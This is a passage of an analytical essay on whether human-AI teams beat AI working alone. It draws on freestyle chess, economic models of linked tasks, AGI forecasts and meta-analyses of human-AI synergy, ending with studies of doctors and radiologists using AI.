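From 2005 to 2008, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight online freestyle chess tournaments open to people, programs and teams of both, so human-machine teams could be compared directly with programs playing alone. Kasparov writes that in the 2005 tournament, the teams dominated even the strongest computers. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a relatively weak laptop. Two American amateurs using three computers won the tournament under the name ZackS, finishing ahead of grandmasters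 with better hardware.

Kasparov attributed the amateurs' win to a better process. They were skilled at "coaching" their computers to look very deeply into positions, which made up for their weaker understanding of chess. He concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat both a strong computer alone and a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

ZackS may instead have won largely by following the engines, since amateurs have less reason than grandmasters to trust their own judgement over a program's. A team can beat its rivals by correcting more of the engine's errors or by overriding fewer of its good moves, and the final ranking does not show which happened. Kasparov, who was not on the team, gives no move-by-move evidence for either. Luck could also have played a large part in a single tournament.

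*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) cites a later study by Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, who compared the same players' results in ordinary and freestyle tournaments. They found no relationship between the two, and suggested that good centaur players might instead be skilled at analysing data or setting up the program. This fits Kasparov's explanation, but we would also expect it if the best players mostly let the engine choose the moves.

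### When the person stopped helping

Branwen dates the turning point to about 2007. Before then, people contributed a good deal by choosing among moves that the program suggested. Afterwards, victories increasingly came from human mistakes that the opposing program could exploit, even clicking on the wrong move. People's main remaining role was to prepare the opening moves before the game. Amodei's "15 to 20 years ago" would put the successful teams somewhere between 2006 and 2011. Shoresh and Loewenstein write that centaurs consistently took first place in the eight freestyle events, the last of which was in 2008.

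These accounts are compatible. If most of the strong entrants are teams, a team will usually win, even if people weaken every team and the winning team is only weakened less than the others. A team's first place therefore does not show that people were still helping.

The quality of the moves is better evidence. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, used the chess program Stockfish 4 to analyse the games from all eight events and compared them with games that computers played alone in the same years. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* covers 850 performances by freestyle entrants and almost as many by computers. The freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places for choosing the same move as Stockfish most often, but slightly fewer than half of the top places for smallest average error.

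Regan's comparison is a little unfair to the teams, since the computers with the smallest errors played in a series of matches that allowed more thinking time. But some teams ran several programs at once, which could have improved their moves without any human insight. At most, the comparison shows that teams and programs were already close, so the person's contribution was probably small by the time the tournaments ended. Nobody ran a comparable series afterwards to measure how that contribution disappeared.

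About nine years passed between the León match and Branwen's turning point. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) summarises Branwen's view as a forecast that no useful combination of people and machines will last more than ten years. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, Branwen expects AI in any field to pass from subhuman to human to superhuman, and then to a fourth stage, which chess has reached. In the superhuman stage, people lose to the program but still understand good play well enough to contribute, whereas in the fourth they are only a handicap.

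Correspondence chess seems to offer people their best remaining chance of improving on an engine's play, because players have days to consider each move and the international federation allows computers. But the great majority of top-level games now end in draws. This could mean that people add nothing to a modern engine, or that engines play so well that there is little room for either to improve. Some players still believe that a careful person helps, for instance by choosing which positions the engine should examine for longer. Even if they are right, the help rarely wins a game, and it takes a great deal of the player's time.

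### A model of a team with a weaker partner

Shoresh and Loewenstein built a simplified chess team to find out how much a weaker partner can add. In place of a person, they used Maia, a program trained on human games to play as people do, at the level of a strong amateur. Its partner was Leela, which was trained only on games against itself. The team played any move the two programs agreed on, and when they disagreed, a "manager" chose between their moves. The team played 1,000 games against a version of Stockfish, scoring one point for a win and half a point for a draw.

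In the first experiment, Maia and Leela were about equally strong. The table shows the average score per game under different managers.

| Player or manager | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team with a strong chess engine as manager | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| Team with a manager trained on the two players' results | 0.54 |
| Team with an "oracle" that could look ahead | 0.80 |

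The strong engine would have scored 0.94 playing its own moves, but it was a mediocre manager. Shoresh and Loewenstein think it picked moves that a strong player could follow up well, but Maia and Leela had to play the rest of the game. The trained manager saw only the position, not the two suggested moves, and learned from the outcomes of games which partner to trust. It managed better than the engine, though it had not been taught chess. This gives some support to Kasparov's idea that a good process can matter more than expertise.

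The oracle simulated how the game would continue after each of the two moves, using the opponent's actual replies. No real manager could do this, so its score shows how much the team could gain in principle.

Shoresh and Loewenstein then replaced Leela with three successively stronger versions, each against a stronger opponent, and left Maia unchanged. With the first version, the engine and the trained manager each still produced a team that beat Leela alone, but with the other two, neither did. The oracle still achieved large gains, but it chose Maia's move much less often. Maia could still contribute valuable moves at a few critical moments, but the engine and the trained manager could not identify those moments.

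A human player would face the same difficulty. Shoresh and Loewenstein checked whether familiar features of a position, such as the number of pieces or king safety, predicted when the trained manager would prefer Maia, and found only small differences, so people could not rely on a simple rule such as trusting themselves in endgames. In terms of the override condition, a weaker partner may still be able to fix some errors for a long time, but it can't do so without spoiling more good moves than it fixes bad ones.

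Real people might do better than Maia because they can think for several minutes, question the program and try out variations. But the synergy in the experiment came from combining two programs with different training, with no person involved, so even where it helps to have a partner that makes different mistakes, that partner could be another AI.

### Blind spots in Go programs

Superhuman programs can still have serious weaknesses. Shoresh and Loewenstein describe how Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat a superhuman program at the board game Go. The new program won, although it was so poor at ordinary Go that human players could easily beat it. People then learned its strategy and used it to beat superhuman programs.

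A program can thus be better than every person on average and still lose to one who knows its weakness. In a human-AI team, a person who recognises the dangerous kind of position could help a great deal by overriding the program. But people had played against these programs for years without finding this strategy, and it was another program that discovered it. The example is therefore a good reason to test a strong AI with a different one, but weaker evidence that people will find its flaws unaided. It matters most where someone is trying to make the AI fail, since ordinary opponents rarely produce such positions by accident.

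### From chess to other fields

A reader of avturchin's post objected that one can't easily generalise from games with limited options and full information to everything else people do. Branwen answered that, if so, Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen should not have held up chess teams as a model. This is a fair reply to people who used freestyle chess to argue that human-AI teams would last, but the objection applies equally to Amodei, who uses chess to argue that they will not.

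In chess, the player and the program both see the whole board, so the player has no information about the position that the program lacks. In the model by Amin and colleagues, AI alone wins sooner when the person already has more of the AI's information, and chess is close to the extreme case. In other work, a doctor may notice that a patient seems frightened, or a manager may know why a customer left. Such knowledge can keep a person useful even when the AI reasons better, but only while the AI lacks it. A person who types it in loses some of that advantage.

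The rules of chess also stay fixed, so what a program learned last year is still true. A company faces new laws, products and competitors, which can make its past experience misleading. People may notice sooner than an AI that the situation has changed, although an AI that learns quickly from a few examples would reduce this advantage as well.

Every chess game has an undisputed result, which helped reveal when human players had become a handicap to their teams. In fields without an agreed score, a person could make an AI's decisions worse on balance for years without anyone noticing. Human-AI teams may therefore survive in such fields after AI alone has become better. The lack of a clear score also makes the AI harder to train.

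Finally, a chess program can play millions of practice games against itself at little expense, as Leela did. Many problems in mathematics and programming allow similar practice, but running a hospital or a company does not. Chess is therefore a closer precedent for software work that automatic tests can check than for deciding what a customer needs.

These differences affect how long human-AI teams keep their advantage more than whether they can lose it. Chess shows that a team can stop outperforming the AI alone even if the person gets no worse. Evidence that teams win today is therefore weak evidence that they will win in ten years.

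The centaur phase lasted nine years in chess, but that is a poor guide to other fields, where it could be shorter or longer. Kasparov recalls that IBM shut down its project soon after Deep Blue's victory and that other chess computing projects lost their sponsors, yet by 2010 a $50 program could easily beat most grandmasters. Companies now spend far more on AI for programming than anyone spent on chess, so the phase could be much shorter there. But a programmer's job, unlike chess, contains many tasks, from fixing a small fault to finding out what a customer wants. Each task could have its own centaur phase, and the job would still need a person until the last of them ended.

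## The view that the answer depends on the domain

A third group thinks the question has no single answer. In their view, AI alone beats human-AI teams at chess because of particular properties of the game, which other kinds of work share to very different degrees. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached this view by studying what happens when companies and hospitals try to use AI. Several economists reached it by modelling a job as a series of linked tasks.

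In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a chess player can hardly do better than defer to the engine. They attribute this to how slowly people calculate, and argue that speed matters little in most work. Where it does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part and leave people in charge of the whole. *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a Narayanan keynote published by AI as Normal Technology, describes a race between people who use AI and AI systems acting alone. Narayanan thinks people can win because every better model is also a better tool. The view is partly a recommendation, however, because he thinks they can win only if governments and companies refuse to let AI systems run things unattended.

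Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that if a person has to approve every action an AI takes, the person either ends up approving actions without scrutiny or loses out to a less safe competitor. They expect the lasting human work to consist of specifying what AI should do, monitoring it and auditing it. Some of this work would not make a human-AI team as defined earlier. For example, a company that lets its claims system settle each claim unattended and audits the system once a year is using AI alone.

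### Six properties of a domain

| Property | AI alone is likelier to win if | A team is likelier to last if |
|---|---|---|
| Checkability | a program can test the result cheaply | only experts can judge the result, and they disagree |
| Headroom | people with tools fall far short of the best possible result | people with tools already come close to it |
| Horizon | the outcome is clear within minutes | the outcome takes years to become clear |
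| Private information | the AI has all the relevant data | people know things that nobody has written down |
| Physical action | the work happens on a computer | someone has to handle objects or patients |
| Required person | buyers and regulators care only about the result | the law or the customer insists on a person |

What matters most at present is probably whether a computer can check the work, because developers can easily train AI on a task when attempts can be scored automatically. Tasks within one profession often differ in this respect. Sorting legal requests by area of law has clear right answers, but reasonable lawyers disagree about how to draft a filing. Automating the drafting would change the profession far more than automating the sorting. Narayanan expects skilled people to move from doing checkable work to evaluating what AI produces. But without an agreed way to score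 that output, errors in their evaluations may also go unnoticed.

An AI learns more slowly when it has to wait a long time for results. AlphaZero learned chess from self-play in hours, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because each round of improvement required real driving and mistakes could be deadly. Clinical trials of a new treatment often take 10 to 15 years. People learn from the same slow results, though, so the wait mainly delays the point at which the AI overtakes them, rather than giving them better judgement than the AI.

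An AI can look better than it is when it relies on information that only people hold. The hospital software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so part of its apparent accuracy came from the doctor's own diagnosis. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such gaps in AI's knowledge to close slowly, because AI may have to learn unwritten knowledge separately in each industry or even each company.

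Physical tasks can keep people in a job after AI can do the best-known part of it. Besides driving, truck drivers inspect the truck, secure the load, make repairs and deal with customers. Karen Levy, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, expects AI to take over these tasks much later than motorway driving.

A legal requirement can preserve a team however accurate the AI becomes, so employment figures are weak evidence that teams do better. Narayanan points out that the number of radiologists has grown and the number of translators has stayed about the same, although machine translation came close to human quality nearly a decade ago. These figures show that employers still want people, but not whether those people improve the AI's work or merely sign off on it.

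None of the six properties is permanent. People can write down what they know, engineers can build simulators and robots, and legislators can change the law. Narayanan expects this to take decades unless self-improving AI speeds it up. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits. The six properties are a better guide to the order in which AI will win domains than to when it will win them.

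### When every step has to work

Coey (2026) uses about the simplest possible model of linked tasks. Let *A* be the work that AI can do and *B* the work that only people can do, each measured by how much finished output it would support. Output is then

*Y* = min(*A*, *B*).

If a company's coding agents can write 100 products a year but its managers can work out what customers want for only five, the company produces five, and better coding agents don't increase its output. Without the managers, *B* is zero, so output is also zero.

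The model also shows why removing a bottleneck becomes more valuable as AI automates the other work. Someone who spends half their time programming and half coordinating with colleagues can raise their output by a third by halving the coordination time. Once AI has cut the programming time to zero, halving the coordination time doubles output. Coey therefore expects companies to automate the bottlenecks one by one until the centaur age ends.

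Many jobs also require every step to succeed. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the examples of a cook who follows most of a recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat. Suppose a job has 20 steps, a mistake in any one of them ruins it, and mistakes are independent. An AI that gets each step right 98% of the time would complete 67% of jobs (0.98²⁰). If a person catches and repairs half of the failed steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and the team completes 82% of jobs (0.99²⁰).

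| AI's reliability per step | Jobs finished by AI alone | Jobs finished with a person | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 67% | 82% | 15 points |
| 99.9% | 98% | 99% | 1 point |

The person is equally skilled in both rows, but the second AI leaves far fewer errors to catch. If a finished job is worth $1,000, the person's checking adds $150 per job in the first row and about $10 in the second, before wages. Checking all 20 steps costs $40 in wages, so the company should keep the checker only with the first AI.

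An AI can also do most steps of a job better than a person and still complete the job less often. Suppose a job has 20 steps that must all go right, and a person gets each one right 98% of the time. The AI gets 19 of them right 99.9% of the time but fails half the time at the other, such as finding out what the client wants. The person alone completes 67% of jobs and the AI alone 49%. A team in which the person does only that one step completes 96%. But if the AI learns to do that step as well as the person, it also completes 96% alone, and the company can save the person's wage.

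This arrangement works only if the company knows where the AI will fail. Narayanan notes that an agent with 70% accuracy may succeed every time on 70% of tasks, or fail unpredictably 30% of the time on any task. In the first case, people can do the tasks it can't and leave the rest to it, but in the second, someone has to check everything. Narayanan's group tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply. Reliability, which includes this kind of consistency, rose by only five or ten percentage points. However, agents that notice and correct their own mistakes will finish more long jobs than the simple multiplication suggests.

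### One check for many steps

Checking every step is expensive, so companies have a reason to check less often. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) study "chains", in which AI does several neighbouring steps before a person looks at the result. Their example is a data scientist who defines a question, fetches the data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings. AI can do the middle three steps in one go, so the data scientist checks only the draft.

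Chaining can justify giving AI a step that a person would do faster if it stood alone. Suppose each check takes ten minutes and the data scientist can fetch the data in five. If AI only fetched the data, checking its work would take longer than fetching the data by hand. But suppose AI already does the analysis and the draft, gets both right in 90% of attempts, and has each attempt checked once, at the end. Allowing for repeated attempts, the data scientist spends an average of 11.1 minutes on checking. If AI also fetches the data, with 95% reliability, that rises to 11.7 minutes. Handing over the extra step adds about 35 seconds of checking and saves the data scientist five minutes of fetching.

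Demirer and colleagues conclude that the best division of work between humans and AI can change abruptly as AI improves. A series of small improvements may change nothing until one more makes it worthwhile to remove several human checks at once.

They find some support for this in American data on the tasks in each occupation and on how people use Anthropic's models. The tasks that AI does tend to be next to each other in the workflow, and AI is more likely to do a given kind of task in occupations where it also does the neighbouring ones. AI does fewer of the suitable tasks in occupations where those tasks are scattered. However, a language model estimated the order in which people do the tasks, so the evidence depends on those estimates.

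When the tasks AI can do are scattered among those it can't, this may protect human-AI teams only for a time. A lecturer can have AI prepare a whole class, but a tutor constantly switches between explaining and working out what the student has misunderstood. Demirer and colleagues suggest that tutoring may go to AI all at once, rather than task by task, when AI can handle a whole session. A job like this could pass from mostly human work to AI alone with hardly any period of human-AI teamwork in between.

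### When tasks multiply each other's value

A person can also become better at the tasks that remain after a machine takes over part of a job. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) assume that the qualities of a job's tasks multiply, so one poorly done task lowers the quality of the whole job. Because a worker's time is fixed, handing one task to a machine lets the worker spend more time on the others.

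Suppose a job has two tasks, the quality of each equals the share of the day the worker gives it, and the job's value is the product of the two qualities. Splitting the day evenly produces 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If AI does one task at a quality of 0.4, the worker can spend the whole day on the other, and the job is worth 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. The AI has raised the job's value even though it does its task worse than the worker did. To replace the worker without loss, it would also have to do the other task as well as someone who spends all day on it. This is a higher standard than matching a worker who does both tasks, and comparisons with unaided professionals don't measure it.

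Gans (2026), in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, applies this to Amodei's May 2026 remark that if AI does 90% of a job, everyone does the other 10%. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents can spend more time on strategy, and the service may improve enough to attract more clients. If it doesn't attract more clients, the same amount of legal work needs fewer lawyers. Amodei's remark is compatible with the forecast of a brief centaur phase, since the last 10% can grow in value until AI learns to do it.

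Who remains in a human-AI team also depends on which tasks AI takes over. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Expertise* that the value of the remaining work depends on whether it requires more or less expertise than the old job did. When software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the exceptions and difficult clients remain, so fewer people qualify and wages can rise as employment falls. If AI takes over the expert tasks instead, the team may survive with a less skilled, lower-paid person in the expert's place.

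Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, extend the idea of bottlenecks to the whole economy. Their model is less strict than *Y* = min(*A*, *B*), but every task is still essential. For example, with ten equally important tasks, one version of their formula gives total output as 1/(1/*Y*₁ + … + 1/*Y*₁₀). If all ten tasks start with equal output, making one unlimited raises total output by only 11%. Making nine unlimited raises it tenfold, and total output becomes unlimited only when all ten are.

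In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth reaches just 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, when the last bottlenecks disappear. These dates are very rough, because Jones and Tonetti estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over, a measurement they call heroic. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI developers' forecasts to the weight economists give bottlenecks.

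The model offers little support for people and AI working side by side. In it, either machines or people do each task, and people keep a role because machines still do some tasks badly or expensively. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices at great speed while people still decide which matrix to invert. This is a reason to expect human work to continue until AI can make such decisions, but not to expect a person to improve the inversion.

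### Comparative advantage

The economics writer Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people might keep working even if AI became better at every task. His argument uses the principle of comparative advantage, under which each producer should do what it is best at relative to its other options. Suppose a given amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. Using the AI as a doctor would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering to gain $1,000 of medicine, so the AI should do the engineering and the person should see the patient.

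Smith thinks the argument holds even if computing gets cheaper, because a richer society would find ever more valuable uses for AI. But the argument requires a scarce resource that AI needs and people don't. Computing power may be such a resource, but energy and land are not, because people need them too. AI could bid up their price until people can't afford them. Smith gives the example of horses, which kept their comparative advantage in pulling things but lost their stables to more profitable uses of urban land. He therefore favours some limit on the energy and land that data centres can use.

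Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, objects that comparative advantage guarantees people something useful to do, but not a decent wage for doing it. He considers an AI that can replace people in all work, including physical work, so that adding AI systems is like adding workers. In a standard model of production, the wage is proportional to *L*^(*a*−1), where *L* is the supply of labour and *a* lies between 0 and 1. If *a* is 0.6 and AI increases the supply of labour tenfold while machinery and technology stay the same, wages fall by 60%. New technology could offset this for many years, but Barnett doubts it could do so forever. He guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

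Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee people a place in every team either. In Smith's example, the person treats patients without AI and the AI designs circuits without people, so everyone still has work even if AI alone outcompetes human-AI teams in engineering. Chaining weakens the argument further, because the extra checks and handovers may outweigh what a person contributes, even at a step they are relatively good at.

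### Three meanings of "in general"

Forecasters who agree about every individual domain can still disagree about whether AI will win "in general", because the phrase can mean at least three things:

- AI alone wins in every domain.
- AI alone wins in the average domain, weighted by economic value.
- AI alone wins in the few domains that decide power and progress, such as AI research and war.

Suppose AI alone outcompeted teams in software, AI research and cyberattacks, that those fields made up 15% of the economy, and that teams remained better at everything else. AI would then have won in the domains that determine how fast AI improves and who can defend themselves, but not in every domain or in the average one. If instead AI alone ran 80% of the economy while people still directed research and armies, the answers under the second and third meanings would be reversed.

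The third meaning matters most for loss of control, but Narayanan and Kapoor's case is least complete there because they expressly leave military AI out of their analysis. The second matters most for employment, but measuring it at current prices can understate how much of the economy AI has taken over, because AI may make that work much cheaper. Suppose AI takes over work that accounts for half of all spending, the price of that work falls by 90%, and people buy twice as much of it. If other spending stays the same, the work's share of spending falls from 50% to 17%. A forecast should therefore fix in advance how much weight each kind of work gets.

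### What current forecasts measure

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) comes closest to the first meaning. Its panel considered an AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record), with the experts putting a 25% chance on a date before 2039 and 25% on one after 2065.

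These dates assume that it happens this century, which has an 80% chance. If it does, there is a 50% chance that it happens by 2050, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%.

DeepMind co-founders Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis expect their milestones much sooner. Legg sees at least an even chance of "Minimal AGI" by 2028, and Hassabis expects artificial general intelligence by about 2030. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity.

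Different definitions explain some of the gap. "Minimal AGI" sounds like a much lower bar than the panel's milestone. An AI could reach it while still losing to the best tax lawyers or actuaries, and a single such occupation would delay the panel's milestone. But Hassabis's test of originality looks harder than most professional work, so there is probably also disagreement about the speed of progress. The panel may be too cautious, at least about software. In April and May 2026, the median expert expected AI to complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% success by the end of the year. METR measured 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey closed.

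Reaching any of these milestones would not show whether AI alone outcompetes human-AI teams. AI that meets the panel's definition could cost five times as much as a professional and fail at a tenth of the tasks, so a team could still be cheaper or more reliable. Conversely, AI alone could displace teams from most office work long before it beat the top tenth of professionals in the last occupation. The panel's definition also compares AI with the professionals of 2025, whereas an AI system in 2047 would compete with people who have the AI tools of 2047.

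## Whether a person improves the work of a stronger AI

Even a correct forecast of when AI will overtake professionals would not show how much a professional can add to the AI's work afterwards. The 2024 and 2026 reviews by Vaccaro and colleagues pool experiments relevant to this question. Most of the experiments took place in laboratories, so medicine, the best-studied profession, is a useful check on the reviews' average results.

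### The pooled results

The experiments measure performance in different units, such as the percentage of correct diagnoses or the error in a predicted house price. To pool the results, the reviewers converted each one to Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores). If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a lead of 5 points. The table gives the averages, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

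| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Measured effects | 370 | 1,955 |
| Team compared with the person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Team compared with the better of person and AI | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The average team using generative AI would score about 5 points more on the imaginary test than a person alone. In the 171 comparisons that included the AI alone, the team would score 3.5 points less than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The two reviews share almost no studies, so the 2026 result is nearly independent confirmation that teams usually do worse than the better of the two alone. It doesn't show that the gap has grown, because the two reviews' intervals overlap widely.

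The comparison is slightly unfair to teams because it uses the score of whichever partner did better, which luck tends to inflate. Suppose a person and an AI would both score 70% in the long run, but each measured score is typically off by 3 points. The higher of the two scores will average almost 72%, so a team that scores 70% will seem worse than one of the partners working alone. This effect shrinks when one partner is much better than the other.

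### When the AI is the stronger partner

In the 2024 review, teams outperformed both partners when the person was better alone (average *g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (average *g* = −0.54).

People would produce part of this pattern even if they followed the AI at random about half the time. Suppose a person scores 60% alone, the AI scores 90%, and the person adopts the AI's answer in a random half of cases. The team scores 75%, which is 15 points better than the person and 15 points worse than the AI. If the AI scored 64%, the gain and the loss would each be only 2 points. Consistent with this, both reviews found that people gained most from AI when it was the stronger partner. But random mixing can never beat both partners, so where the person was stronger and the team beat both, people must have had some skill at choosing when to follow the AI.

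If this pattern holds as AI improves, teams will go from gains to losses on each task where AI overtakes people. However, the experiments compare different tasks, not the same task before and after the AI improved. In the 2026 review, AI outperformed people mainly on decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of answers, and teams might do badly on those tasks for a reason other than the AI's lead. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving the same people the same task with increasingly strong AI. Shoresh and Loewenstein did this in chess, but with a program in place of the person.

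### Decisions, creative work and divided labour

Teams did better on creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, than on decision tasks. In the 2024 results, their average *g* compared with the better partner alone was 0.19 on creation tasks and −0.27 on decision tasks. The difference was statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks was not, with only 34 measured effects and a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.48. MIT Sloan's press release, *Humans and AI* (2024), overstated this result by claiming that teams were often better than either partner at many creative tasks.

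Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work suits teams because it combines inspiration with routine work. A person designing an image can supply the idea and leave the details to the AI. The 2026 review points to another explanation. People and AI performed about equally well on creation tasks, so teams may have done better there only because AI was not yet better than people. If so, teams will lose this advantage as AI improves at writing and design, but if the first explanation is right, they will keep it for as long as people have the better ideas.

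In most decision experiments, both partners answer the whole question and the person then chooses between the answers. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 review gave each partner a fixed part of the task. Their average *g* was 0.22, but the interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to support a conclusion. In the 2026 review, teams that divided the work did better relative to the stronger partner alone than teams that did not (*p* = 0.031).

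This result is suggestive at best. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and about one in 20 features with no effect will pass such a test by luck. They call the result a hypothesis for future experiments, but there is a good reason to expect it to hold. If the AI does part of a task without showing its answer to the person, the person can't make that answer worse by overriding it.

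### Limits of the averages

About 94% of the variation in the 2026 results on synergy reflects real differences between experiments, and the rest is chance. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular workplace. It also comes from only 54 experiments. Leaving out eight with unusual results shrinks the shortfall from 0.35 to 0.20, which is still clearly a loss. The benefit over the person alone may be somewhat exaggerated, since smaller experiments reported larger benefits.

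The 2026 review includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take a long time to appear, so most participants will have used much weaker AI than today's. Today's AI probably outperforms people on more of the tasks, which should make synergy rarer, but people have also had more practice with AI since those studies.

AI agents did nearly all the work of the 2026 review, from screening 15,495 records to extracting the numbers. A model from a different company rechecked the numbers from 30 papers and found no errors, but the sample was so small that up to one paper in ten could still contain one. The same model disagreed with 17% of a sample of decisions about which papers to include, in cases where it could not open the full text. Vaccaro and colleagues also checked small samples themselves. Scattered errors like these are unlikely to turn a loss into a gain.

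A more serious gap is that the 2024 review left out tasks that neither a person nor an AI can do alone. A team that succeeds at such a task has synergy by definition, so both the review and the public debate may underrate what teams can do at the limit of their abilities.

### Teams that never find out whether they were right

The main challenge to the pessimistic reading is *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026), from a group led by researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. The group re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review. In the typical experiment, participants worked through about 30 cases in a single session, without practice, and never learned whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave any participants the correct answer after each case.

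People in such an experiment have little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Teams tended to do better when people got feedback, by an estimated 0.34, although the interval (−0.01 to 0.69) just includes zero.

The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers. Teams with both explanations and feedback beat the better partner by an average of 0.30, while teams with explanations but no feedback fell short by 0.31. People may need to see outcomes to learn which explanations to believe. That might also explain why the 2024 review found no overall benefit from explanations, which many researchers had hoped would make people better at using AI.

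The evidence for this is thin. Only 24 measured effects come from teams with both explanations and feedback, and the interval for their gain (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. None of the 74 studies compared participants who got feedback with participants who didn't, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked a dozen other features and found that none reversed the result, but they still ask for direct experiments.

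In three studies with data on individual cases, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to agree with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals about its performance. Agreeing more often raises the team's score towards the AI's but can't raise it above that. To outperform the AI, people have to learn where it fails.

People can learn when a stronger AI is likely to be wrong only from its failures, which become rarer as it improves. In 30 cases, an AI that is right 90% of the time makes about three mistakes, which is hardly enough to reveal a pattern. If the AI is right 99% of the time, a person would need about 1,000 cases to see ten mistakes. Feedback should therefore close most of the gap between people and a strong AI fairly quickly, but help people surpass the AI only slowly.

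At work, feedback may also be late or unreliable, and Berger and colleagues note that both make learning harder. A doctor who sends a patient home may never hear that the diagnosis was wrong. So the laboratory studies that gave instant, correct feedback could overstate how much people learn on the job, while single sessions without feedback understate it.

### Whether better AI is also better help

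Teams might improve if developers built AI to be a good partner. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models that are best at doing a job are also best at helping with it. For each of seven work tasks, a model did the task itself in one condition, and in the other it wrote guidance for a weaker model, which then did the task. A panel of AI judges compared the results without knowing how they were produced, and the researchers repeated the experiment ten times.

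On five of the seven tasks, the model that did the task best was not the best at guiding the weaker model. Guidance often made the weaker model's work worse. On three tasks, it did better with no guidance than with any model's guidance, and only one model's guidance improved its work on average.

Narayanan's case for human-AI teams depends on every better model also being a better tool, and these results are evidence against this. If developers mostly train AI to complete tasks, AI alone could outperform human-AI teams by a wider margin with each new model. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* draws a similar lesson from research by economist Alex Moehring, and advises companies to design AI tools and human-AI teams differently.

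But the worker in CentaurBench is a weaker model, and people may respond to advice differently. They can ask what a suggestion means, or ignore it because they know the customer. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* argues that benchmarks without people are poor at measuring how well AI works with a user who asks follow-up questions or needs to check the output. CentaurBench comes closer to measuring this than most benchmarks, but it can't show how much a person would gain from the same guidance.

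### Doctors who use AI

Medical studies rarely compare the doctor alone, the AI alone and the two together. The table shows which comparisons some of the best-known studies made and what kind of cases they used.

| Study | Cases | AI alone? | Team? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists with AI predictions | Past X-rays | Yes | Yes |
| Doctors using GPT-4 | Written accounts of real patients | Yes | Yes |
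| Google's AMIE against doctors | Simulated patients | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's o3 against internists | Written accounts of complex cases | Yes | No |
| Microsoft's MAI-DxO against doctors | Simulations based on real cases | Yes | No |
| AI that adjusts insulin doses | Real patients | Yes | No |
| AI advice in Kenyan clinics | Real patients | No | Yes |
| Breast screening with divided reading | Real patients | No | Yes |

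Only the top two studies had all three arms, and neither took place during the care of patients.

In the radiology experiment, Moehring and several colleagues gave radiologists an AI's predictions for chest X-rays. The AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their average accuracy. They could have raised their average by accepting every prediction, so they must have lost a good deal of accuracy when they combined its predictions with their own judgment. Gérard Cachon, quoted by Wharton, thinks radiologists need to learn which conditions AI reads reliably, so that they can leave those to it and concentrate on the rest.

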